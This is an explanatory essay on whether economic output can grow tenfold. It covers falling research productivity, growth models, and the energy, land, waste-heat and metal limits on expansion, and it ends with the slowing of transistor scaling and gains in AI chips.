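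Guzey and colleagues also test whether different assumptions could eliminate the fall in chip research productivity. They start from the eightfold rise in semiconductor research and assume that half of it now goes to products other than transistors for chips, that the average researcher produces a quarter as many ideas because the most talented people moved to software, and that older companies are half as effective. Under these assumptions, research productivity doubles. The calculation shows how sensitive the result is to unmeasured changes, but all three assumptions are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues say they don't believe that research productivity really stayed constant.

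### Harder ideas, poor institutions or weak markets?

Ritter (2026) stresses in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that we can't tell why research productivity fell from the fall alone. Many economists think people found the easiest ideas first. Another possible cause is the "burden of knowledge". As a field grows, students take longer to reach its frontier, specialise more narrowly and need larger teams to cover what one person once knew. Both explanations suggest the decline is hard to reverse.

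Others blame the way universities and governments organise research, as the White House science office also seems to. *There is still plenty of low-hanging fruit in science* argues that discoveries open new areas of research as well as exhausting old ones. For example, Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism led to relativity, and quantum mechanics created dozens of new fields. On this view, easy discoveries remain, but peer review, paperwork and a preference for older researchers keep people from making them. The essay adds that hindsight makes past discoveries look easier than they were, since people had wheels for thousands of years before anyone put them on luggage.

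Bad institutions probably waste a good deal of research, but they are unlikely to explain most of the decline in research productivity. Productivity also fell in the work behind Moore's law, much of which was done by competing companies that didn't need to satisfy a grant committee. Slate Star Codex argues that progress has never kept pace with the number of people trying. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50 percent a year. Two cities held annual marathons in 1900 and more than 800 do now, yet the marathon record has not fallen any faster. A pattern found in so many activities probably doesn't come from recent changes to universities.

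A newer explanation is that companies still find ideas as easily as before but get less growth from them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of R&D had risen on average. Firms whose patenting grew faster also raised their output per worker faster, and this link was about as strong as in the past. But the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain had declined.

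According to Asterisk, the 2025 version of the work found that the average firm's patents per dollar of R&D had risen by 50 percent since 1977, although the figures vary so much that the rise may not be real. Firms were also producing three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk's explanation is that markets reward innovation less. Other studies find that productivity inside the average American firm has grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms have been taking market share from more productive ones.

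This is the strongest evidence against the view that discovery itself is getting harder, but patents are an uncertain measure of ideas. A company can file several patents on one invention to deter rivals, and a patent may resemble later ones because its field is fashionable. Fort and colleagues also found that share prices now rise less when a firm receives a patent. That could mean markets reward good ideas less, or the average idea is worth less.

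The disagreement matters most for what might restore growth. If markets are the problem, better competition policy could help, and the past decline need not continue. If ideas are getting harder to find, only more research or better research methods will help. Under either explanation, each point of growth now takes more research than it used to.

### A model in which ideas get harder to find

Economists work out what this means for the future with a simple model, which starts from the fact that everyone can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers to have one each, but they can all use the same recipe or design. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, so having more researchers can make everyone richer.

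In the form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses, with one simplification, the model is

growth rate of A = θ × S × A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, θ is a constant, and β measures how much harder each gain makes the next one. For simplicity, the equation leaves out duplicated work, so doubling the number of researchers at any moment doubles the rate of progress. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers would produce constant growth for ever, and a 20-fold rise in research would have raised growth 20-fold, which the American data clearly rule out.

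For A to grow at a steady rate, S × A^(−β) has to stay constant. Research effort must then grow β times as fast as technology, so

steady growth rate of A = growth rate of S / β.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Growth comes from research within the model, but its long-run rate depends on a factor outside it, usually the growth of the population that supplies the researchers.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 for the whole economy, and Jones rounds it to 3. An earlier calculation in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) compared research effort growing by 4.2 percent a year with growth of 1.61 percent a year from ideas, which implies a β of about 2.6. The figure for Moore's law is only 0.2. Chip research became less productive every year, but chips also improved by 35 percent a year, so the extra effort per unit of improvement was small.

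The same equation shows how much research a tenfold gain requires. Multiplying both sides by A gives the amount by which technology improves in a year, and adding up all the years since A was negligible gives

A^β = β × θ × (all research done so far).

A tenfold gain in technology, A, requires the total of all research ever done to grow by a factor of 10^β. That factor is about 1,260 if β is 3.1, 1,000 if β is 3, and about 400 if β is 2.6. For a tenfold gain in transistors per chip, where β is 0.2, it is only about 1.6.

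In the estimate for the whole economy, A stands for TFP, not GDP, and higher TFP also leads to more capital. If α in the growth-accounting formula is one third, a tenfold gain in TFP eventually raises output per worker about 32-fold. A tenfold gain in output per worker therefore requires only a 4.6-fold gain in TFP, which takes about 117 times the research done so far. Jones's own model uses a broader measure of technology that already includes this extra capital, so output per person rises in proportion to A. If β is still about 3 on that measure, a tenfold gain in output per person requires about a thousand times the research.

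These numbers are more attainable than they look, because exponential growth got the world this far. If research effort keeps growing by 4 percent a year, it will grow 117-fold in about 120 years and 1,260-fold in about 180. But the numbers depend on a rule fitted to less than a century of American data. β also includes any decline in the effectiveness of markets or universities, so the estimate would be too pessimistic if a reform reversed that decline.

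### Lasting and temporary sources of past growth

If long-run growth depends on the number of researchers, the formula would need the population to grow by 4 to 6 percent a year to sustain economic growth of 2 percent. America kept growing by 2 percent with much slower population growth. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) divides the growth of American GDP per person since the 1950s into its sources. The figures are in percentage points a year.

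| Source | Contribution | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|
| A rising share of resources in research | 0.7 | No |
| More education per worker | 0.5 | No |
| Better use of people's talents and other resources | 0.3 | No |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | No |
| Population growth, which supplies more researchers | 0.3 | Only while population grows |
| Total | 2.0 | |

Jones classes the first four as temporary because each is a share or level with an upper limit. Investment in research, software and other intellectual products rose from about 1 percent of American GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent, but that share can't rise forever. Schooling increased by just under one year per decade in the twentieth century, and each extra year made a worker about 6 percent more productive, which added roughly half a percentage point to annual growth. Schooling has now nearly stopped increasing.

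Growth from better use of talent came largely from opening professions that had excluded most of the population. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. Further progress is possible, but the gain from removing a barrier can't be repeated.

When all four sources run out, only the 0.3 points from population growth remain. At 0.3 percent a year, a tenfold gain in output per person takes about 770 years, versus 116 years at 2 percent. The exact split is uncertain, as Jones acknowledges, and it depends on the model being correct about which sources last. But the education figure does not rest on any theory of ideas, and losing education's contribution alone would cut growth by a quarter from its past rate.

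The slowdown appears to have begun. American research employment grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1 percent from then until 2014. In Japan its growth fell from 3.3 percent to 0.5. American TFP growth in private business fell from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent afterwards. The fall was even steeper in manufacturing, from 1.6 percent to 0.4. Manufacturing output is the easiest to measure, so this is evidence against the explanation, which some people suspect, that official figures miss the value of free online services.

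### What happens if populations fall?

Even the 0.3 percent figure depends on the population continuing to grow. Women in high-income countries now have an average of 1.7 children, but a population needs slightly more than two per woman to replace itself. Without immigration, such a population eventually shrinks. If the share of people in research stays the same, the number of researchers shrinks too.

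The formula for total research shows why a lasting decline in research effort would end growth rather than only slow it. Suppose that research effort has grown by 4 percent a year for a long time. All past research then equals about 25 years of work at today's rate. If effort now shrinks by 1 percent a year forever, all future research will add only another 100 years of work at that rate. Total research can therefore never exceed five times its present amount. With β at 3.1, this limits technology to 5^(1/3.1), or about 1.7, times its present level.

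The table applies the same calculation to other paths, again with β at 3.1.

| Future growth of research effort | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) | Years to a tenfold gain in technology |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 3.6 | about 180 |
| 2% a year | 2.3 | about 320 |
| 1% a year | 1.9 | about 580 |
| None | 1.7 | about 31,000 |
| −1% a year | 1.5 | never |

If A is TFP in the narrow sense, output per worker rises by more than the middle column shows, and the ceiling in the last row is about 2.2 times today's level. With constant research effort, growth never stops, but after a century it is a fifth as fast as at the start.

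Jones calls the outcome an "empty planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. This extreme result depends on birth rates staying low for centuries, which nobody can forecast. A nearer and more certain effect is that the population of rich countries can no longer supply a growing number of researchers as it did in the twentieth century, so any growth in research effort must come from elsewhere.

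### Is 2 percent the default?

The world still has many potential researchers. Jones, quoted by Karnofsky in *One Cold Link*, estimates that fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research full-time. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. In 1970 both were too poor to contribute many new ideas, but Chinese universities now do so on a large scale. Women made up only 12 percent of American inventors in 2020, and Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century.

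This reserve is large but finite. Growing at 4 percent a year, the number of researchers would take about 59 years to increase tenfold. That growth could hold off the slowdown for two generations if countries trained and paid that many people, and if the new researchers were as able as the existing ones. Research employment in the rich countries has recently grown much more slowly than 4 percent a year, so China and India would have to supply most of the increase.

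Another reason for optimism is the longer record. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but argues that people have also become better at finding them, and that growth sped up over most of history. The semi-endogenous model can explain much of that acceleration through a feedback loop in which a larger population produced more ideas, which supported a still larger population. Falling birth rates break this loop, so without some new source of research effort, the past acceleration is a poor guide to future growth.

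The steady 2 percent annual growth in American GDP per person came from a research effort that grew much faster than the population, longer schooling, wider access to skilled work and more people in jobs, not from a natural rate to which the economy returns. Subtracting the contributions of schooling and employment leaves growth of 1.3 percent a year in Jones's figures. Ritter reports that American GDP per person has grown by about 1.4 percent a year since 2000. If nothing new comes along, growth of 1 to 1.5 percent is therefore a better guess than 2 percent for the next few decades, with a further decline once the share of people in research stops rising.

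Jones suggests that growth may have stayed at 2 percent for so long because a major new technology, such as electricity or semiconductors, arrived every few decades, and that AI could be the next one.

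## Is there enough energy, material and room for waste heat for an economy ten times larger?

More research can raise output only if the economy has enough energy and materials and the Earth can shed the waste heat. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, agree that some law of nature must eventually stop growth, but they think it "very unlikely" that physical limits would prevent explosive growth this century if AI automates most work. They estimate that people use only about 0.01 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and that on energy alone the planet could support 1,000 to 10,000 times as many workers, human or digital, even if each used as much energy as the average person does now. They could not think of a plausible case in which a law of nature, rather than a lack of engineering skill, stops growth early.

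In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes an economy in which robots keep building more robots, factories and solar panels until natural resources run out. If this economy captured 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, it would have about a million watts per person, compared with about 2,400 today. Shulman expects the Earth's ability to release heat to be the hardest limit to get around.

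A tenfold gain in world output is a much smaller step than either of these, and simple arithmetic can test it.

### How much energy would it take?

A harsh test is to assume that energy use rises in step with output, so that an economy ten times larger uses ten times as much energy. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) has a similar total, just over 600. Spread over the roughly 31.6 million seconds in a year, 633 exajoules is an average of 20 trillion watts, or 20 terawatts. Ten times that is 200 terawatts, which is 0.12 percent of the roughly 173,000 terawatts of sunlight the Earth intercepts.

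The test is harsh because energy use has grown more slowly than output. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that energy use has risen sixfold since the first edition of the Statistical Review in the 1950s, while the world economy has grown fourteenfold. If that relationship continued, a tenfold gain in output would need only about five times the energy, or 100 terawatts.

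Nachtrieb and Smith also list how much fuel is in the ground and the sea. Dividing each total by 6,330 exajoules, the larger economy's yearly energy use, gives the number of years that fuel alone could supply it.

| Fuel | Resource (exajoules) | Years at 200 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 578,000 | 91 |
| Oil | 33,400 | 5 |
| Natural gas | 27,400 | 4 |
| Uranium, in ordinary reactors | 5,620 | 0.9 |
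| Deuterium, for fusion | 15.8 trillion | 2.5 billion |

Solar power is the only energy source that is both large enough for an economy ten times larger and already cheap. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, might fuel commercial fusion plants, but these are still in development. Uranium would last far longer in breeder reactors, which extract dozens of times more energy from it, but few countries have built them. Coal is the only fossil fuel that could power such an economy for more than a few years, and burning it would be disastrous for the climate.

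### How much land would solar power need?

A solar plant produces much less per square metre than its panels can at noon, because of night, clouds and the gaps that keep one row from shading the next. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, measured the land use of large American plants. A summary in DP Tribune gives their results as 447 megawatt-hours per acre a year for fixed panels and 394 for panels that follow the sun, which need wider spacing. These are average outputs of 12.6 and 11.1 watts per square metre.

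The land needed is the power divided by the output per area:

200 trillion watts / 12.6 watts per square metre ≈ 16 million square kilometres.

Tracking panels would need 18 million square kilometres. Either area is close to that of Russia and is 11 or 12 percent of the world's land.

This overstates the need, because the 200 terawatts include energy that engines and power stations waste. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that fossil fuels supply 86 percent of primary energy, which counts the energy in fuel before it is burned, and that burning them wastes roughly two thirds of their energy. Today's 20 terawatts therefore deliver only about 8.5 terawatts of useful energy. Supplying ten times that, 85 terawatts, directly as electricity would need about 7 to 8 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Australia. The area needed would probably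 be somewhere between that of Australia and that of Russia, because batteries and the production of synthetic fuel for aircraft also waste energy.

Even the lower figure is about five times the area of all existing towns and cities, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 1.5 million square kilometres. More efficient panels would need less area. Deserts could provide much of the remaining area, and so could the oceans, where Shulman suggests floating panels, though building and connecting them at sea would cost more.

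Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, are much less optimistic. They start from an estimate that renewable sources could in practice supply between 200,000 and 1 million terawatt-hours a year, or 23 to 114 terawatts, given other demands on land. They then extend the past relationship between energy and output into the future. They find that without a breakthrough such as commercial fusion, world GDP is limited to between 1.3 and 14 times its 2017 level, so a tenfold gain is impossible across most of that range.

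However, Hein and Rudelle count a unit of renewable electricity as equal to a unit of fuel, even though burning fuel wastes some of its energy. After adjusting for that waste, ten times today's useful energy would require about 745,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which is within their upper estimate. Their lower estimate would still support about 2.7 times today's useful energy. The two scenarios also exclude nuclear fission, which could expand without a breakthrough.

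More importantly, their renewable limit comes from choices about land use, not from physics. Hein and Rudelle acknowledge that it depends on how far people favour energy over other uses of land, and even their upper estimate is only 0.1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Their result does show that a tenfold gain based on renewable power would require societies to give up a great deal of land, and many societies now resist giving up far less.

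### How much would waste heat warm the Earth?

Hein and Rudelle's ceiling rises to between 1,784 and 7,003 times the GDP of 2017 with fusion or with solar satellites that beam power to Earth. Waste heat then sets the limit. Nearly all the energy people use eventually turns into heat, whether it has moved a car or run a computer.

Today's energy use of 20 terawatts, spread over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. Ten times as much would come to 0.4, and a hundred times as much to about 4, which is close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre from the sun.

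A warmer planet radiates more energy to space, so the surface warms until outgoing heat again matches incoming heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give an approximate formula for the rise in temperature:

ΔT ≈ T × Q / (S × (1 − A)).

Here T is the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 degrees Celsius), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3). If Q is 0.4 watts per square metre, the warming is 288 × 0.4 / 952, or about 0.12 degrees. Hein and Rudelle used a different model and found 0.012 degrees of warming today, which implies the same 0.12 degrees at ten times today's waste heat.

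Both models leave out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. With feedbacks included, climate scientists' best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 3 degrees. The last column of the table scales that estimate to the waste heat.

| Energy use | Waste heat (watts per m²) | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
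| Today | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.1 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2 °C | 3 °C |

A tenfold rise is therefore tolerable, but a hundredfold rise would be a serious climate problem. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) finds that waste heat alone would warm the Earth by 7 degrees at about 12,000 terawatts, 60 times the energy use of the tenfold economy. Shulman's million watts per person comes to more than 8,000 terawatts, so reactors supplying it would make much of the planet dangerously hot.

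Energy sources differ in how much heat they add to the Earth. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar satellites add heat too, because they collect sunlight that would have missed the Earth. Solar panels on the ground add less, because the sunlight that falls there mostly turns into heat anyway. Hein and Rudelle treat these panels as adding none, but Balbi and Lingam point out that panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb some light that would have gone back to space. They calculate that even perfect panels, which would turn all the light they receive into electricity, would add about 0.3 units of heat for each unit of electricity.

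Real panels convert only about a fifth of the light, so a given amount of electricity needs more dark surface. The extra heat for each unit of electricity is roughly

(share of light the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) / panel efficiency.

Suppose a solar panel reflects 10 percent of sunlight and converts 20 percent to electricity. On grassland that reflects 20 percent, it adds half a unit of heat per unit of electricity. On pale desert sand that reflects 35 percent, it adds 1.25 units. A nuclear plant that drives its turbines with steam turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so it releases three units of heat for each unit of electricity it supplies. Generating 85 terawatts of electricity would add 0.5 watts per square metre with such plants and 0.1 to 0.2 with solar panels.

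Carbon dioxide becomes a problem long before waste heat does. Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate that greenhouse gases from human activity already trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times the effect of today's waste heat. Energy-related emissions passed 38 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's review *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. An economy that used ten times the energy with the same mix of fuels would emit 380 billion tonnes a year. Each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 degrees, so one year of those emissions would add about 0.17 degrees, more than the formula gives for all the waste heat of the tenfold economy. A tenfold gain on today's fuels would severely damage the climate. Countries can avoid this by switching to cleaner energy, but no technology can stop energy use from producing heat.

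### Would copper and steel run out?

Metals remain after use, unlike fuel, and people can recycle them. The amount in use at any time therefore matters more than the amount mined each year.

Copper is a hard case because electrification depends on it. The US Geological Survey puts world reserves at about a billion tonnes, which would last 43 years at today's mining rate of about 23 million tonnes a year, and only about four years at ten times that rate. But reserves include only deposits that companies have found and can mine profitably with present technology. In 1970 they were about 280 million tonnes. Mines have since produced more than twice that amount, yet reserves have more than tripled because companies found new deposits and learned to use poorer ones. Shulman cites this history as a reason to doubt that minerals will run short.

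Copper could still become scarce in a much larger economy. Buildings, machines and cables now contain roughly 500 million tonnes of it. An economy ten times larger that used copper as people do today would need another 4.5 billion tonnes, more than four times current reserves. That is nearly all the copper in ordinary deposits, which geologists estimate at about 5 billion tonnes, including deposits not yet found.

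An economy ten times larger could use poorer copper ore, but miners would have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Ore that contains 0.5 percent copper yields one tonne of metal for every 200 tonnes of rock. At 0.25 percent, miners must dig and crush 400 tonnes, which takes about twice the energy and leaves twice the waste. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more copper than the known deposits, but most of it is spread through ordinary rock at less than 0.01 percent. There is enough copper in the crust, but extracting it could become too expensive.

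Aluminium can replace copper in many cables. It conducts electricity about 60 percent as well as copper for the same thickness, so an aluminium cable of equal capacity is thicker, but it weighs only half as much. Power companies already use aluminium for most overhead lines. It makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so supply is not a concern, but smelting it takes a lot of electricity and the thicker cables don't fit everywhere. Motors and electronics would probably keep using copper while long cables switched to aluminium.

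Once the copper is in place, the amount that still has to be mined depends on recycling. If 5 billion tonnes were in use and products lasted 30 years on average, 167 million tonnes would go out of use each year. Mines would have to supply 83 million tonnes a year if half of that were recovered, almost four times today's output, but only 17 million if 90 percent were recovered, less than they produce now.

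Steel is a smaller problem. Roughly 32 billion tonnes are in use worldwide, or 4 tonnes per person, and present reserves of ore contain nearly 90 billion tonnes of iron. Increasing the steel in use tenfold would take over three times those reserves. But in rich countries the amount in use tends to level off at around 10 to 15 tonnes per person, once people have buildings, railways and cars. If eight billion people each had 12 tonnes, the world would need another 64 billion tonnes, which present reserves could supply. The amount of steel in a robot economy of the kind Shulman describes might not level off, but iron makes up about 5 percent of the crust, so that economy too would face high costs long before it ran out of metal.

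### Which limits would bind first?

Sunlight, the rate at which the Earth sheds heat and the quantity of each element in its crust are physical limits, but none of them prevents a tenfold gain. The cost of low-grade ore and clean power, and people's choices about how much land to cover with solar panels, can stop growth just as firmly. They usually do so in particular places, well before the world as a whole reaches a physical limit.

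Erdil and Besiroglu consider such bottlenecks separately from the laws of physics and take them more seriously. They reason that economic growth has become about 30 times faster since early farming and has met one new bottleneck, slow population growth. A simple statistical rule for rare events then gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. They lower this estimate, partly because the world could use about a hundred times more land for building and a thousand times more energy, and conclude that such bottlenecks are "unlikely" to block explosive growth. (They put today's energy use at 40 terawatts, about twice the usual figure, so energy use has more room to grow than they say.) But global totals are a weak guide to whether a company can get a power line, cooling water or a permit.

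*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on cities, describes heat from buildings, traffic and industry as an important contributor to the urban heat island, the tendency of cities to be warmer than the surrounding countryside. A dense district might release 30 watts per square metre. Ten times as much would be 300 watts, more than the Earth absorbs from the sun per square metre on average. To avoid this, the economy would have to spread out or move its heaviest energy users away from where people live.

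Whole regions would also warm more than the global average. The mainland United States uses about 3 terawatts on 8 million square kilometres, so it already releases nearly 0.4 watts of heat per square metre, the level the whole world would reach if its energy use grew tenfold. Balbi and Lingam cite climate simulations in which 1.2 watts per square metre in the United States and western Europe warmed those regions by 0.44 to 0.54 degrees. If warming rises in proportion, a tenfold increase in American energy use would warm the country by about 1.5 degrees, unless much of the energy came from solar or wind.

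Electricity grids are a tighter constraint today. An all-electric economy with ten times today's useful energy would need more than 20 times as much electricity as the world now generates. DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* describes the grid as a major challenge even for the current shift to renewable power. Grids are under the most pressure where growth in demand is concentrated. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA. Nachtrieb and Smith report that technology companies are already planning data centres in orbit, partly to avoid strained grids and heavy water use.

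Water would limit nuclear power more than solar. A nuclear plant with cooling towers evaporates about 2.5 cubic metres of water for each megawatt-hour it produces. Generating 745,000 terawatt-hours a year with such plants would evaporate nearly 1,900 cubic kilometres, almost half the fresh water that people now take from rivers, lakes and wells each year. Plants can instead be cooled with seawater, which restricts where companies can build them, or with air, which makes the electricity more expensive.

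Permits are entirely a choice. Rich countries often restrict the building of homes, factories and power plants, and Shulman accepts that this is costly. He expects the restrictions to give way in an AI-driven boom, because a few places would allow construction, become enormously rich and put pressure on the rest to follow. In his view, civilian nuclear power never created this pressure because a country with reactors could not export cheap electricity worldwide or gain a military advantage from it.

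Shulman's example of such a haven is the United Arab Emirates, which would be too small to power an economy ten times larger. Solar plants covering the entire country would produce about one terawatt, just over 1 percent of the 85 terawatts needed. A haven could house factories and data centres, and its success might well change minds elsewhere. But for world output to grow tenfold, several very large countries would still have to provide space, or countries would have to agree on the use of the oceans.

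### How fast could people build it?

Solar power generated nearly 2,700 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 0.3 terawatts. The increase of 600 terawatt-hours from the year before was, according to the IEA, the largest ever in a year for any source of electricity, apart from rebounds after economic shocks. At that pace, reaching 85 terawatts would take more than 1,200 years.

Building this much solar power is manageable if the economy grows slowly. At 2 percent growth, output takes 116 years to rise tenfold. Over that time, solar power would have to add, on average, about 11 times as much each year as it did in 2025. Once the full 85 terawatts were in place, replacing panels that last 30 years would require new panels equal to about 40 times the 2025 increase every year. Annual installations could reach both levels with decades of moderate growth.

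Solar power is growing much faster than that. It grew 30 percent in 2025, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). If that rate continued, solar would reach 85 terawatts in about 21 years. In the last of those years, however, the world would have to add nearly 20 terawatts, as much as it uses today from all sources. This would take about 1.6 million square kilometres of land, more than all existing towns and cities cover.

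Explosive growth would require solar to expand even faster. If the economy grew 30 percent a year, output would grow tenfold in nine years, and solar would have to grow about 87 percent a year to keep up. Physics does not rule this out. Shulman notes that in sunny places, the best solar cells take about eight months to generate the energy used to make them. At 87 percent growth, making new panels would therefore use roughly 40 percent of all solar output. New factories would also need energy, and Shulman concedes that recovering the energy used takes longer when production expands quickly.

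China is the fastest recent example of large-scale building. Erdil and Besiroglu find that its economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, with a peak of about 15, and they think AI could help double the peak rate. But China was catching up and could buy its machines abroad, whereas the world as a whole would first have to build the factories that make them.

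## How much further can computers and other machines improve?

An economy ten times larger could have better machines as well as more of them. Most of computing's past gains came from making transistors smaller. Engineers have nearly exhausted that method, although computers are still very far from any physical limit. Many other machines have little room left to improve.

### Why has shrinking slowed?

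In a modern transistor, the voltage on a part called the gate switches the current through a short silicon channel on or off. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible successors to silicon, puts the minimum length of a silicon gate near 10 nanometres, about twenty repeats of the crystal's pattern. With a shorter gate, some current leaks through even when the transistor is off. A thinner channel gives the gate more control, but in a film a few nanometres thick, surface defects slow the electrons.

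A transistor shorter than about 5 nanometres leaks too much current to turn off properly, according to *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of transistors made from carbon nanotubes. It leaks because of quantum tunnelling, in which an electron has some chance of crossing a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. That chance grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner.

The same review attributes most of the heat in today's chips to leakage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) disagree in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips). Forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to dominate, but a new transistor shape cut it by orders of magnitude, and a 2014 measurement put it below 2 percent of a processor's energy use. Leakage still constrains designers, who must avoid the transistor lengths and voltages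 at which it would surge.

The limit on voltage explains why chips run hot. Each switch uses energy roughly proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C, the capacitance, is the charge stored per volt. If engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage by 30 percent, C falls by 30 percent and V² by half, so a switch takes about a third of the energy. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each switching 1.4 times as fast, and the heat per square millimetre stays the same. If the voltage can't fall, a switch takes 70 percent of the old energy, and the denser chip gives off 40 percent more heat per square millimetre even at the same speed.

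At room temperature, lowering the gate voltage by 0.06 volts cuts leakage current tenfold at best. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, and today's chips use about 0.7.

Printing smaller features has also become expensive. Early extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML, their only supplier, cost €100–120 million each, and the latest type costs more than €350 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*. The new machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55, up from 0.33, which makes the smallest printable feature 40 percent smaller. However, with today's six-inch masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), they print only half the usual area at a time. The chipmakers TSMC and Samsung now plan to adopt the machines, and a move to twelve-inch masks agreed with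 ASML could raise each machine's output by 40 percent, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). ASML (2026) expects the larger masks to be ready for advanced production by 2033.

Chipmakers still name each generation after a length, such as "2 nanometres", but nothing on the chip is that small. A better guide to density is the distance between neighbouring gates multiplied by the height of a standard block of logic. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives both figures for the generations planned by imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main manufacturers. The last column is calculated from those two figures.

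| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing (nm) | Block height (nm) | Density (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Today | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

A 3.2-fold gain in density over twelve years is a doubling every seven years. At the old pace of a doubling every two years, density would rise 64-fold over the same period. Even the slower pace depends on inventions that no factory yet uses in mass production. TSMC (2026) expects just as modest a gain in the nearer term, with its A13 process, due in 2029, needing 6 percent less area than the process introduced a year earlier.

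### What replaces smaller transistors?

Manufacturers can build upwards. Every logic circuit needs two complementary kinds of transistor, which now sit side by side. imec expects companies to start placing one on top of the other in about 2033, and this accounts for much of the later gain in the table. TSMC also stacks whole chips, and plans a package for 2028 that holds about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. Stacking saves energy by shortening the distance data has to travel, since chips use a great deal of energy to move data. But a stack has more transistors under each square millimetre of surface, and their heat has to escape through that surface.

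New materials might allow smaller switches. Molybdenum disulphide forms sheets three atoms thick that still conduct well, and researchers have made simple processors from it. Trakarnvanich and colleagues propose a test for transistors made from such materials. With gates shorter than 10 nanometres, they must match the best silicon transistors on at least three of five measures, such as current and variation between devices, but no published device has done this.

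Specialised design has recently contributed more than either. Rubin, the AI chip that NVIDIA put into full production in 2026, performs 35 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. Its predecessor, Blackwell, performs 10 quadrillion. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) attributes the 3.5-fold gain to 1.4 times as many processing blocks, twice as much low-precision arithmetic in each block and a clock that runs 1.25 times as fast. The number of transistors rose only 1.6-fold. Speed on 16-bit numbers also rose only 1.6-fold, because NVIDIA did not widen that part of the chip. Rubin draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell, so 4-bit operations per joule only about doubled.

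Lower-precision numbers can't deliver many more such gains. Over the past decade, AI developers went from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits, and there is little or no room to go lower, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Software can get more work out of the same chip. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which imply that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves every six to eight months. At that pace, a tenfold saving takes about two years. Improvements in how companies run finished models add to this saving. In an early test of one model, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that Rubin systems did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell systems, a much larger gain than the rise in peak operations per joule. Faster memory and better software probably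 explain much of the difference.

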